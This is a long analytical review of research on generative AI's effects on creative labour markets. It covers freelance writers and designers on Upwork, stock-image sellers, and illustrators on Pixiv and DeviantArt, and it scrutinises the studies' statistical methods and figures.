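The label did not matter in the games experiment either. Conlon and Schwardmann told only some consumers whether a human or AI had designed each game. Those who were told offered 6.0 cents more for AI games than for human ones, and those who were not offered 6.8 cents more. The gap between the two groups was well within chance. Telling consumers that the human designer would receive their payment also made no difference, though they remembered the label correctly for 93 percent of games.

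These two experiments measured a premium of about zero, but only for work by strangers. The label in the games experiment described a participant "who worked with an AI", so the experiment compared AI-assisted people with a machine and did not test work made without AI. Abel and Johnson asked readers for money halfway through the story, when curiosity about the ending may have outweighed their doubts. Their readers also paid in private, whereas some people may buy human-made work partly to be seen doing so. Neither experiment included anyone with a following, so neither tested whether fans would pay for a new book by a writer they love.

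In the earlier Rosen illustration, a human premium of 25 percent cancelled the effect of a free machine. A premium of 1 percent, close to Abel and Johnson's estimate, would reduce the loss for the seller of talent 1 only from 64 to 62 percent. The 1 percent premium is probably more realistic for commodity creative work.

### How much of success is luck?

Real markets run only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would have been a hit with different early listeners. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by running the same market several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

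One group of participants saw only the names of bands and songs, and their choices provided a measure of each song's appeal. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All download counts started from zero.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group that chose independently. Salganik and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when every song has the same share of downloads to 1 when one song has them all. A second experiment made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly in a grid. Inequality rose further, and the success of each song became harder to predict.

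The same song did well in some worlds and poorly in others. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. The market share of the most appealing songs varied most from world to world. Luck therefore affected how successful a very good song became more than whether it succeeded.

Some of the steepness that Rosen attributed to talent therefore came from listeners following one another, as in Adler's theory. But the songs were free, so the experiment can't show whether a newcomer could win the star's audience by charging less, the point on which Rosen and Adler disagree most sharply.

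A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants inverted download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the inverted ranking did not hold across the market as a whole. Promoters therefore have a reason to buy early plays, and cheap AI music might find an audience if someone can fake its first listeners.

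Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, and thought the short list of songs had weakened it in their experiment. If so, a flood of AI songs could make listeners rely even more on popularity, which would protect musicians who already have an audience and make it harder for unknown ones to get started. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used the same 48 songs throughout and did not test how new entrants would affect a market.

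### How working creators react

Creators may overestimate their advantage. In *Creative destruction*, before seeing any of the AI's work, amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game, before playing it. People who expect to beat AI have little reason to retrain or look for other work early.

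Watching the AI also improved people's later games. Consumers rated them as more creative and polished, although their offers did not clearly rise. The designers took less pride in these games, by 0.14 standard deviations. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports interviews with the writers from the study of famous authors' styles. Learning that they had preferred AI writing shook their confidence in their own taste and led some to question what good writing is.

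Chen and colleagues found that many illustrators using AI sacrificed quality to save time. With AI, the average picture scored 53 out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. After about an hour, however, further work with AI brought almost no improvement, and many artists stopped around then. Most of those working without AI continued up to the time limit. Because the artists used AI as a tool, the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to competition from it.

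Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues stress that 36 percent of the artists produced a worse picture with AI than without it, and that most of these artists had also spent less time. But scores vary from one picture to the next, so some artists would have done worse the second time even without AI. The 36 percent therefore overstates the share of artists whose work AI made worse.

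The incentives were also unusual. Each round had eight prizes, from 2,000 to 10,000 yuan, so an artist with little chance of winning lost nothing by stopping early. A freelancer has to satisfy the client, but may also stop early if the client accepts adequate work. Someone on a fixed fee who finishes a 150-minute job 24 minutes early earns 19 percent more per hour, but only until clients notice and pay less. The experiment had no clients, so it could not show this response.

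Chen and colleagues conclude that intermediate quality may become an inefficient choice for companies, much like the hollow middle that Zhang and Zhang predict. The data from Chen and colleagues don't show a hollow middle yet. Working times split into two clusters, but the pictures' scores still had a single peak, with fewer poor pictures and more good ones.

Evidence on creators who face AI rivals comes from outside the laboratory. Kim, Jin and Lee found that illustrators on the art-sharing site Pixiv who were highly exposed to AI images avoided the tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of franchises.

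## Freelance platforms: who lost work, and at what price

Freelance platforms keep a record of job posts, bids and hires, so researchers can see whether clients stop ordering. The experiments could not test this because their writers and artists had no clients. Clients on the platforms can also react quickly, since someone who buys one article at a time can simply not buy the next one. Brookings points out that an ordinary employment contract changes slowly and covers a mixture of tasks, from answering emails to attending meetings, so early use of AI may not show up in employment statistics.

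### Clients posted fewer writing jobs

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) examines 1.2 million fixed-price jobs posted on a large global platform between July 2021 and July 2023. It compares posts for "automation-prone" work (writing, software and engineering) with posts for more manual work (data entry, video and audio), grouped by the skills clients asked for. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone work fell by 21 percent relative to manual work. Writing fell most, by 30 percent, followed by software and web development at 21 percent and engineering at 10 percent. In the year after the image generators came out, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent relative to the same manual work.

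Job posts fell most in the fields that people most often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes ChatGPT a more likely cause than an unrelated slump.

The result for writing is more robust than the result for images. The main regression by Demirci and colleagues gives small and large countries equal weight each week. If one adds up all the posts instead, their published shares imply that writing posts fell by about 29 percent relative to manual work, but graphic design posts by only about 1 percent. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which also used data from a leading freelance platform, found no significant effect of image generators on image work.

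The estimated fall in writing posts also depends on the comparison group. Video's share of all posts rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent after ChatGPT's release, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. Relative to data entry posts alone, writing posts fell by 22 percent.

Among employers who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release, maximum budgets in automation-prone fields rose by 5.7 percent relative to manual work. The abstract of the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) accordingly describes the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. But an average can rise without anyone earning more. Suppose a shop used to post a $50 job for product descriptions and a $250 job for a buying guide. If it now writes the descriptions with ChatGPT, its average budget rises from $150 to $250, but freelancers receive $50 less in total. Teutloff and co-authors, whose study is summarised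 in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs, which fits this explanation.

The freelancers who remained also faced more competition for each job. Bids per post rose by 8.6 percent in the automation-prone fields, so the average bid was less likely to succeed. Its chances were already low, since clients on this platform awarded only about a quarter of their posts.

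### Fewer jobs, and a misleading 2 percent

Job posts measure demand from clients but don't show what freelancers earn. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), the paper behind the Brookings article, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It estimated that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing, proofreading and copyediting got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. After the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, it estimated that designers, image editors and artists got 2.1 percent fewer jobs and also earned 5.2 percent less.

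The 2 percent figure is almost certainly too low. In an average month only 18 percent of the freelancers in the writing analysis started a job, so most of the monthly counts were zero, and zero has no logarithm. Hui and colleagues therefore transformed the counts with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and also works at zero. A fall of 0.02 in the transformed count means a fall of about 2 percent when counts are large, but not when they are near zero. If 18 freelancers out of 100 have one job each and two of them lose theirs, the number of jobs falls by 11 percent, but the average transformed count falls by only 0.018, which would be read as a fall of about 2 percent.

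The paper's other estimates are consistent with a larger loss. Writers' chance of getting any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth by the paper's estimate, and those who did get work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these amount to a fall of about 14 percent in the number of jobs. A Poisson regression, which can include months without jobs without transforming the data, also gives 14 percent. Similar checks for image workers suggest a fall of roughly 3 to 8 percent.

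The earnings figure also leaves out writers who found no work. If a tenth of the writers who would have found work in a month found none, and the rest earned 5 percent less, total earnings fell by nearly 15 percent. This estimate is rough, because the writers who found no work may not have been typical earners and the 5 percent fall among the rest could be due to chance.

The design probably understates the losses for two reasons. The comparison group includes programmers, who also lost work according to Demirci and colleagues. Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, so anyone who had already closed their account is missing. On the other hand, some writers who lost work on Upwork may have found clients elsewhere, which the data don't capture.

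Freelancers seem to have lost orders more than they cut prices. Hui and colleagues found that higher-quality freelancers, who charge more per job, did not lower their prices significantly. In the studies of translators that the review *AI and jobs* covers, earnings fell without a significant change in price. In the earlier Rosen illustration, fees fall, but only for freelancers who stay fully booked. People who start a job in one month out of five or six are not fully booked, so they lose income as soon as a client leaves.

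### Do clients now choose on price?

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked on Upwork for signs of labour commoditisation, in which skill counts for less and price for more. In March 2026 they collected the profiles of 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022, along with the 2.26 million contracts those freelancers had won since January 2021.

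Siddiq and Zhang divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-presentation (title, description and listed skills), credentials (education, past employment and portfolio), reputation (reviews and badges) and the posted hourly rate. They call the first three human capital, the economists' term for what makes a worker productive. A language model turned the text into lists of numbers, so that similar profiles got similar numbers. For each quarter, they then fitted a model that predicts from a profile how many contracts the freelancer won.

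They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to find out how much each part contributes to the prediction. The method adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose there are only two parts, text and price, and the average freelancer's demand is 0.65 on the model's scale. For one translator, the text alone gives a prediction of 0.95, the price alone gives 0.70, and both together give 1.05. The text adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.325. The price adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.075. The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between the average and the full prediction.

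Siddiq and Zhang compared how these contributions changed in occupations with high and low AI exposure, which they measured as the share of an occupation's tasks that could be done in half the time with a language model. This share ranges from zero for graphic design and music production to 0.8 for translation.

| Change after ChatGPT, most exposed occupations compared with unexposed ones | Whole period | April 2025 to March 2026 |
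|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The effects were still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

The 7.8 percent figure means that the skill parts of a translator's profile now predict about 7.8 percent less demand than before, compared with the profile of someone in an unexposed occupation. It does not mean that clients give skill 7.8 percent less weight. The total had to fall because the contributions must add up to predicted demand, and translators won fewer contracts. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and stress that the contributions of all three skill parts fell by similar amounts, while the contribution of price rose.

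That division may have a simpler explanation. The model has no variable for a freelancer's occupation, but the profile text often indicates it. For 57.5 percent of freelancers, the person with the most similar self-description works in the same broad category, compared with 18.6 percent under random pairing. Suppose clients order fewer translations but choose among translators as before. Because only the text identifies translators in the model, the text's estimated contribution will fall for good and bad translators alike. Hourly rates are much less closely tied to occupation, so their contribution need not fall. It could even rise if freelancers in exposed occupations charge less than average and clients across the platform are shifting towards cheaper freelancers.

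The better test of commoditisation compares freelancers within occupations. Siddiq and Zhang split the sample in half, first by the strength of freelancers' human capital before ChatGPT and then by hourly rate. The stronger half's lead in demand over the weaker half shrank by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The more expensive half's lead over the cheaper half shrank by 3.2 percent more, which could be due to chance. In the last four quarters, the figures were 10.3 and 7.9 percent, and both are statistically significant if freelancers are treated as independent of one another.

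However, exposure scores vary across 102 job categories rather than across the 49,610 people, so Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the scores among the categories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. For the last four quarters, 17 percent of the shuffles gave a skill effect at least as large as the real one, 12 percent gave a price effect at least as large, and only 0.5 percent gave both. The evidence that clients moved towards cheaper freelancers is therefore suggestive and comes mostly from the last year of data.

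The profiles add another source of doubt, because Siddiq and Zhang saw each one only once. A translator who rewrote a profile in 2024 appears with the new text in every quarter since 2021. Freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing, and they may have lost the most. Everyone who joined after 2022 is missing too, including any newcomers who won work by charging very little. The hourly rates also date from 2026, but this probably matters less, because the rates freelancers earned on hourly contracts before ChatGPT have a correlation of 0.85 with their 2026 posted rates. Only reputation changes over time in the data, because Siddiq and Zhang could rebuild each person's reviews quarter by quarter from the contract records.

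The results also provide little evidence about image makers. Graphic and logo designers have an exposure score of zero, so they serve as a comparison group for translators, even though clients have been able to use image generators since 2022.

On Upwork, freelancers in exposed occupations found fewer jobs. This clearly contradicts one prediction of Fukui and colleagues' model of commoditisation, in which interchangeable workers are paid less but find jobs more easily.

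### Did the best freelancers lose more?

Hui and colleagues drew wide attention by suggesting that top freelancers suffered most. They measured quality in six ways and tested whether better freelancers, by each measure, lost more jobs and more income. The table shows where they did, counting only differences large enough that chance alone would produce them less than 5% of the time, the usual standard.

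| Measure of quality | Writers, jobs | Writers, income | Image workers, jobs | Image workers, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past jobs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Past earnings | Lost more | Unclear | Lost more | Lost more |
| Skill level that past clients asked for | Lost more | Unclear | Lost more | Lost more |
| "Top Rated" badge | Lost more | Lost more | Unclear | Unclear |
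| Hourly rate | Lost more | Lost more | Unclear | Unclear |
| Success rate on past jobs | Lost more | Lost more | Lost more | Lost more |

Better freelancers lost more in 14 of the 24 tests, and none of the 24 clearly shows them losing less.

Freelancers with higher past earnings lost a larger share of their income. The estimate is an additional 1.7 percent fall in monthly income for past earnings about 2.7 times as high, which is one unit on a scale like a logarithm. Someone with ten times the past earnings of another writer lost about 4 percentage points more income on the paper's scale. The best-known version of the finding contains a mistake. In INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the association that publishes the journal, Hui says that each 1 percent increase in past earnings brought the additional 1.7 percent fall. If that were so, a freelancer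 who had earned twice as much as another would have lost more than their entire income.

A more serious problem is that the transformation that made the average loss look like 2 percent also exaggerates the difference between writers who had more work and those who had less. Suppose top writers start a job in 40 months out of 100 and other writers in 5, and ChatGPT reduces both groups' jobs by a tenth. The top group loses four jobs per hundred months and the other group loses half a job. On the transformed scale, the top group's fall is 0.035 and the other group's is 0.004, so the top group's loss appears eight times as large although the proportional loss is the same. Several of the six measures, such as past earnings and the badge, partly reflect who was already getting work. Siddiq and Zhang's comparison of stronger and weaker freelancers has the same weakness. They used the logarithm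 of contracts plus one, and their measure of human capital has a correlation of 0.71 with a freelancer's existing demand.

A good record did not protect freelancers, and the best probably lost more dollars because they earned more. Whether they lost a larger share of their income remains open. Other researchers' results are mixed too. *AI and jobs* notes that the losses of high-quality workers are not always statistically significant. Hui and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their August 2023 draft that generative AI might narrow gaps among workers, but they left this out of the 2024 abstract. Neither they nor Siddiq and Zhang calculated how the share of platform earnings going to top freelancers changed.

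There is good reason to think the best freelancers might lose a larger share, because hired work lacks joint consumption. Suppose one copywriter charges $100 an hour and another, half as productive, charges $50. If AI standardises half of the work in the way Fukui and colleagues describe, the better writer produces only 41 percent more, and a client should pay no more than about $71 an hour for that. A writer who still asks for $100 loses the order. A popular novelist whose price falls can hope to sell more copies, but a copywriter can sell only the hours in a working week.

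Reputation may also matter less. Good reviews reassure clients who have to order work before seeing it, but clients can now read a five-cent AI draft before deciding whether to hire anyone. Hui and colleagues also suggest, as explanations, that weaker freelancers may have adopted AI more readily and that top freelancers may do kinds of work that AI replaces more easily.

If the best freelancers are fully booked, however, they should be the last to lose work. The clients they turn away go to others, who would feel a fall in demand first. This probably applies to a small group of designers and ghostwriters with waiting lists, but the averages on Upwork come from a market in which most freelancers have time to spare.

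### Larger contracts at almost the same hourly rate

Teutloff and co-authors found that in jobs AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices, which makes a first job harder to get. In writing experiments, by contrast, AI narrowed the gap between writers by helping weaker ones most.

The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by Chin, Kala and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work for people. The researchers used a language model to identify Upwork posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output, and compared them with other posts in the same category and month.

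| AI-related posts compared with other posts | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | 41% higher |

Clients therefore pay more for AI-related projects mainly because the projects are larger. For a freelancer with idle time, a contract with 41 percent more hours at a 1.5 percent higher rate brings in 43 percent more. A freelancer who is already fully booked earns only 1.5 percent more by switching to AI-related work, because they have no spare hours to sell. The comparison also can't show that AI made any project larger, since clients with bigger projects may be more likely to mention AI.

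Chin and colleagues also published how Upwork's job posts divide among categories. The table gives the categories closest to creative work.

| Category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 8.6% | 10.0% | +16% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.6% | 10.5% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.2% | 1.1% | −11% |
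| Professional and business writing | 0.5% | 0.4% | −20% |
| Content writing | 1.8% | 1.3% | −31% |

Content writing, which includes blog posts and articles, lost almost a third of its share in one year, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Graphic design kept nearly all of its share, which fits the doubts about the earlier estimates for image work. Chin and colleagues do not give the total behind these shares, but they do report that all posts fell between early 2023 and early 2025, and that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast. Graphic design may therefore have offered less work even though it kept most of its share.

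They also compared the mix of Upwork posts with what people ask ChatGPT to do. Content writing makes up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled and 1.3 percent of Upwork posts. In 43 of 63 categories, the share of Upwork posts changed as one would expect if ChatGPT replaces freelancers, falling where the category was more prominent in ChatGPT use than on Upwork and rising where it was less prominent. The other 20 moved the opposite way, including six that gained share although people use ChatGPT heavily for such work.

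Between 2023 and 2025, AI-generated writing came to make up a smaller share of AI-related work, while video production, social-media campaigns and marketing automation made up a larger share. Clients who hire someone to use AI increasingly want a finished video or a running campaign, and text they could generate themselves has become harder to sell.

### Where freelancers went

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, by Chin and colleagues, summarises a study by Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu (2026), which found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their previous fields and bid on more valuable contracts. Their specialised skills limited how far they could move. Some others left the platform.

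There aren't enough higher-value contracts for everyone. If a hundred copywriters who used to bid on $50 jobs all bid on $500 jobs, the number of $500 jobs stays the same, and each writer's chance of winning one falls. Bidding for better work helps the freelancers who do it first or well, but it means more competition for the people who already held those contracts.

Liu and colleagues studied freelancers' move into programming, where jobs on the platform paid about 40 percent more than others. ChatGPT made it easier to write code, and after its release freelancers directed more of their bids to programming jobs. Freelancers with a perfect rating raised the programming content of the jobs they bid on by 7 percentage points, from 36 percent. Everyone else, most of whom had no reviews, raised it by 1.4 points. When the researchers grouped freelancers by past income instead, those who had earned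 something before ChatGPT raised it by 11 points, while those who had earned nothing slightly reduced it.

Freelancers who had earned money before and bid only in fields exposed to generative AI lost 11.6 percent of their monthly income on the platform, compared with those who bid only in less exposed fields. Those who stayed in the exposed fields without moving towards programming lost 20.8 percent, while those who moved had no clear loss. A typical earner made $493 a month, so a 20.8 percent loss comes to about $1,230 a year. Ninety-two percent of the freelancers lived in developing countries, where annual output per person averages about $6,800, so the loss is large by local standards.

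The difference between movers and stayers overstates what moving would do for an average writer. People who can learn to program while bidding for work probably differ from those who can't, and might have coped better even if they had stayed. Competition for programming work also increased. Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that bids per job rose by about 22 percent in exposed fields that rely on programming, compared with 9 percent in other exposed fields. By 2026 moving into programming was also less safe. Web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 2 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any category, while mobile development's share rose by 2.3 points.

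Other freelancers stay in their field and use AI to work faster. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, calls their situation an "adoption bind" because their clients can use the same tools instead of hiring them. If AI cuts the time needed to write a set of product descriptions from six hours to two, the freelancer earns more per hour as long as the fee stays the same. But the client could now also do the work in two hours, or in less time by accepting a worse result.

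## Image marketplaces and art-sharing sites

A freelance illustrator on Upwork competes for one client's order, while a stock photographer sells copies of the same picture to many buyers and competes with every other picture that fits a buyer's search. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image marketplaces before and after it allowed AI-generated pictures.

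### A marketplace that admitted AI images to some searches

The marketplace's customers are businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and the artist receives 33 percent of the net price. On a $30 plan for ten images, the artist receives $1 per image. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would let artists sell images made with generative AI, and the change took effect about six months later. Artists must label such images. If the platform catches an artist lying about this, it suspends the account and removes all of the artist's images.

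The platform barred AI images from its "editorial" category, which covers news pictures and pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright. After the change, AI images could therefore appear in searches for "tennis ball" but not for "Starbucks". Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market and used the 395 brand terms as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis.

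Before the change, the numbers of images and artists followed similar trends in the brand and open markets. But 82 percent of new images in the brand markets sold, compared with 24 percent in the open markets. Artists might also have moved from open markets such as tennis balls to brand markets such as Starbucks, which would make the losses look larger than they were. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on brand markets whose images least resembled those in the open markets, and got largely the same results.

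The latest estimates come from the abstract of a talk by Goldberg in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Change in markets open to AI images, relative to brand markets | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

Some older figures that still circulate are too small, including the 78 percent rise in images and 39 percent rise in sales reported in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025). This is partly because the 2025 draft treats coefficients on a logarithmic scale as percentages. A coefficient of 0.786 means e^0.786, or 2.19, times as many images, which is a rise of 119 percent. The rise in sales should likewise have been 48 percent.

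### What buyers chose

Buyers were willing to choose AI images. If a market used to make 100 sales, the 2026 estimates imply that it made 182 afterwards, about 110 of AI images and 72 of images made without AI. Sales of images made without AI therefore fell by 28. These figures are rough because each estimate is an average over many small markets.

The artists lost these sales even though AI images were no cheaper for buyers. In the Rosen illustration, a free machine product hurts human sellers partly by forcing them to cut prices. Here the platform fixed the price, so the artists lost income only because they made fewer sales.

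New images made without AI also became less likely to sell. The 5 percent fall in their sales rate given in the abstract is probably in percentage points. Sales fell by 28 percent and the number of images by only 15 percent, so sales per image must have fallen by about 15 percent.

The 29 percent fall in artists working without AI includes those who switched entirely to AI images as well as those who left the platform. Sales of non-AI images fell by about the same percentage, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. The average number of images per remaining artist rose by about 20 percent, either because they worked more or because less productive artists stopped.

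Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not how often. An image licensed a thousand times counts the same as one licensed once, so the data would miss a change in sales of the rare bestsellers. They argue that this matters little, because buyers want images nobody else has used. They also couldn't see when an image sold, so they assumed it sold in the month it was published. When they instead spread sales over later months in the 2025 draft, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the estimated growth in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 percent, while the estimated fall in sales of non-AI images stayed at about a third. The loss to artists working without AI is therefore better established than the growth of the market. Neither version provides much evidence about royalties on images uploaded years earlier, which may be a large part of an established photographer's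 income.

It is unclear why artists uploaded 14 percent fewer non-AI images in the six months after the announcement, when few AI images were on sale. Some may have given up because they expected competition from AI. Customers may also have started to generate their own images with outside tools. Goldberg and Lam think this unlikely, because the platform mainly sells reliable licences. If customers did switch, AI images on the platform caused only part of the later losses.

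### Which subjects and which sellers lost most

The estimates in the 2025 draft give mixed support for its abstract's description of small niche markets as "particularly at risk". Goldberg and Lam split the markets at the median size of 374 images, and the table shows their results converted to percentages.

| | Smaller markets | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +163% | +85% |
| New images made without AI | −13% | −25% |
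| Sales of images made without AI | −23% | −38% |
| Chance that a new non-AI image sells | −7.2 points | −4.2 points |

AI images gained a larger share of smaller markets than of larger ones, and the chance of selling a new picture made without AI also fell more there. But artists working without AI lost a larger proportion of their sales in popular subjects. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldberg and Lam found that these artists were moving into niches, while AI images clustered in a limited range of styles and subjects. Niches may protect these artists for a while, although AI images had multiplied fastest there.

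Pictures of people need a signed release from the person shown, which is hard to supply when a generated face happens to resemble someone. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this gives photographers some protection. The output of images made without AI fell by 17 percent for pictures of people and 23 percent for other subjects. But sales of such images fell by about 31 percent in both groups.

Goldberg told Waikar that most sellers are individuals or groups of two or three, though some firms offer tens of thousands of images. Goldberg and Lam measured how concentrated sales were with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares. The index is 1,000 for ten equal sellers and 10,000 for a monopoly. Across all sellers it averaged about 1,200 and hardly changed after the platform admitted AI images, so the new AI sales were probably spread over many newcomers.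 Among images made without AI, it rose by 539 from an average of about 1,400.

Much of that rise may reflect the smaller number of sellers. The 2025 estimate is that the number of artists working without AI fell by 22 percent. If that share of equally large sellers stopped, an index of 1,400 would rise to about 1,800. Still, sales without AI became more concentrated while their total shrank, as in the Rosen illustration with a free machine. An artist who used to make 20 of every 100 such sales would need 28 percent of the remaining 72 to sell as many as before. Goldberg and Lam measured concentration within each search term and did not calculate the share of the top 1 percent of artists across the platform.

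### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, is free to browse. Artists use it to find an audience, then earn money by selling monthly subscriptions to extra work, taking commissions, or selling printed books, either through Pixiv's own services or on other sites.

NovelAI released an anime-style image generator on October 3, 2022, for as little as $10 a month. By November, 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of comics. The generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes consistent from panel to panel, as comics require. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch.

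Fewer than 0.5 percent of these established creators switched to posting mainly AI pictures. Newcomers uploaded about 90 percent of the AI content. Illustrators who arrived with AI posted 15 pictures a month on average, while established ones posted 1.6.

In the six months after the launch, established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to those of comic artists. Comic artists faced some AI competition too, so the true effect may be larger. Illustrators in the top 1 percent by number of posts before the launch, who had uploaded more than 12 a month, cut back by about 15 percent. Those in the bottom half uploaded about 7 percent more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches or details. The number of posts doesn't measure popularity or pay, so this result is weak evidence about stars.

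Kim and colleagues also report a larger fall in uploads, of 14.3 percent, among commercial illustrators, who linked to shops or subscription pages in most of their posts. The fall is larger because of the comparison with commercial comic artists. In the same regression, commercial illustrators' uploads rose about 6 percent relative to those of other illustrators after the launch, while commercial comic artists' uploads rose about 12 percent relative to those of other comic artists. The result is therefore weak evidence that illustrators with something to sell cut back most.

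Pixiv users save pictures they like as bookmarks. After the launch, new bookmarks per post fell about 30 percent for illustrations relative to comics. The estimate follows the same posts over time, so the drop does not come from illustrators posting weaker pictures. The largest losses were in the franchises with the most AI pictures. If one franchise had 30 more AI posts per 100 earlier illustrations than another, its human-made illustrations typically lost about 30 percent more of their bookmarks. The same pattern for uploads was much weaker and could be due to chance. AI pictures were popular enough to compete, with 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with 75 for other illustrations.

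The most exposed illustrators moved into slightly more franchises, about 0.06 more a month, or one extra every 17 months. Their use of the tags most common on AI pictures fell by two or three percentage points from about 20 percent.

Uploads and bookmarks don't measure income directly. A new bookmark may lead to a new subscriber, but existing subscribers keep paying even without new bookmarks. An illustrator who relies on requests from new admirers could lose income sooner than one with subscribers. Kim and colleagues classified only 2.3 percent of the illustrators as commercial, so most people on Pixiv have little income from it to lose. Artists may also earn on sites that Kim and colleagues could not observe, including freelance platforms, where graphic design kept nearly all of its share of job posts.

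### Lost audience or hidden work?

Illustrators might post less because fewer people look at their work, or because they don't want AI companies to copy their style. Lin (2024) argues for the second explanation in *Hiding From Generative AI*. On November 11, 2022, the art site DeviantArt introduced its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made all artwork on the site available as training data. It reversed the default after two days, but many artists had already stopped posting or closed their accounts. Some sued in January 2023.

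Lin followed artists whose work DeviantArt's staff had featured before 2021 and who did not use AI. After DreamUp arrived, the number of works posted by 4,388 digital artists fell 21 percent relative to the number posted by 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and woodwork. Other methods give falls of 10 to 19 percent, not all of them clearly distinguishable from chance. The estimates leave out artists who had closed their accounts before Lin collected the data, so they probably understate the fall.

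The best evidence that artists hid their work comes from 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted 24 percent less on DeviantArt, but their Instagram posts changed little. They seem to have kept making pictures but shown fewer of them on DeviantArt, which had offered users' pictures for AI training. They did not hold back their best work in particular. Pictures they posted on both sites had always received more likes on Instagram than those they posted only there, and this gap stayed about the same.

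Lin also found no clear fall in views or downloads per work, but the estimate for views is so imprecise that a fall of a quarter would fit the data. Favourites, DeviantArt's nearest equivalent to bookmarks, are a better test. By Lin's preferred method, favourites per work fell by 6 percent, with a margin of error from a 21 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so a loss as large as the one on Pixiv is unlikely. The simple average fell by 22 percent, which Lin attributes to a small number of superstar works, so the most popular artists may have lost some attention even if the typical artist did not.

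An earlier case separates the two explanations more clearly. In summer 2020, the photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its pictures for AI research. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, studied the photographers whose work was in the release. According to Lin's summary, they uploaded 40 percent fewer new pictures, and the professional and more popular ones cut back most. Competition from AI pictures can't explain the drop, because image generators were not yet a commercial rival.

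Lin also describes a study of the Chinese art site LOFTER by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose. Artists there posted 40 to 50 percent less after the site introduced an image generator, and their posting did not return to its old level when the site removed it. A lasting loss of trust would explain this continued drop better than competition from the site's own tool.

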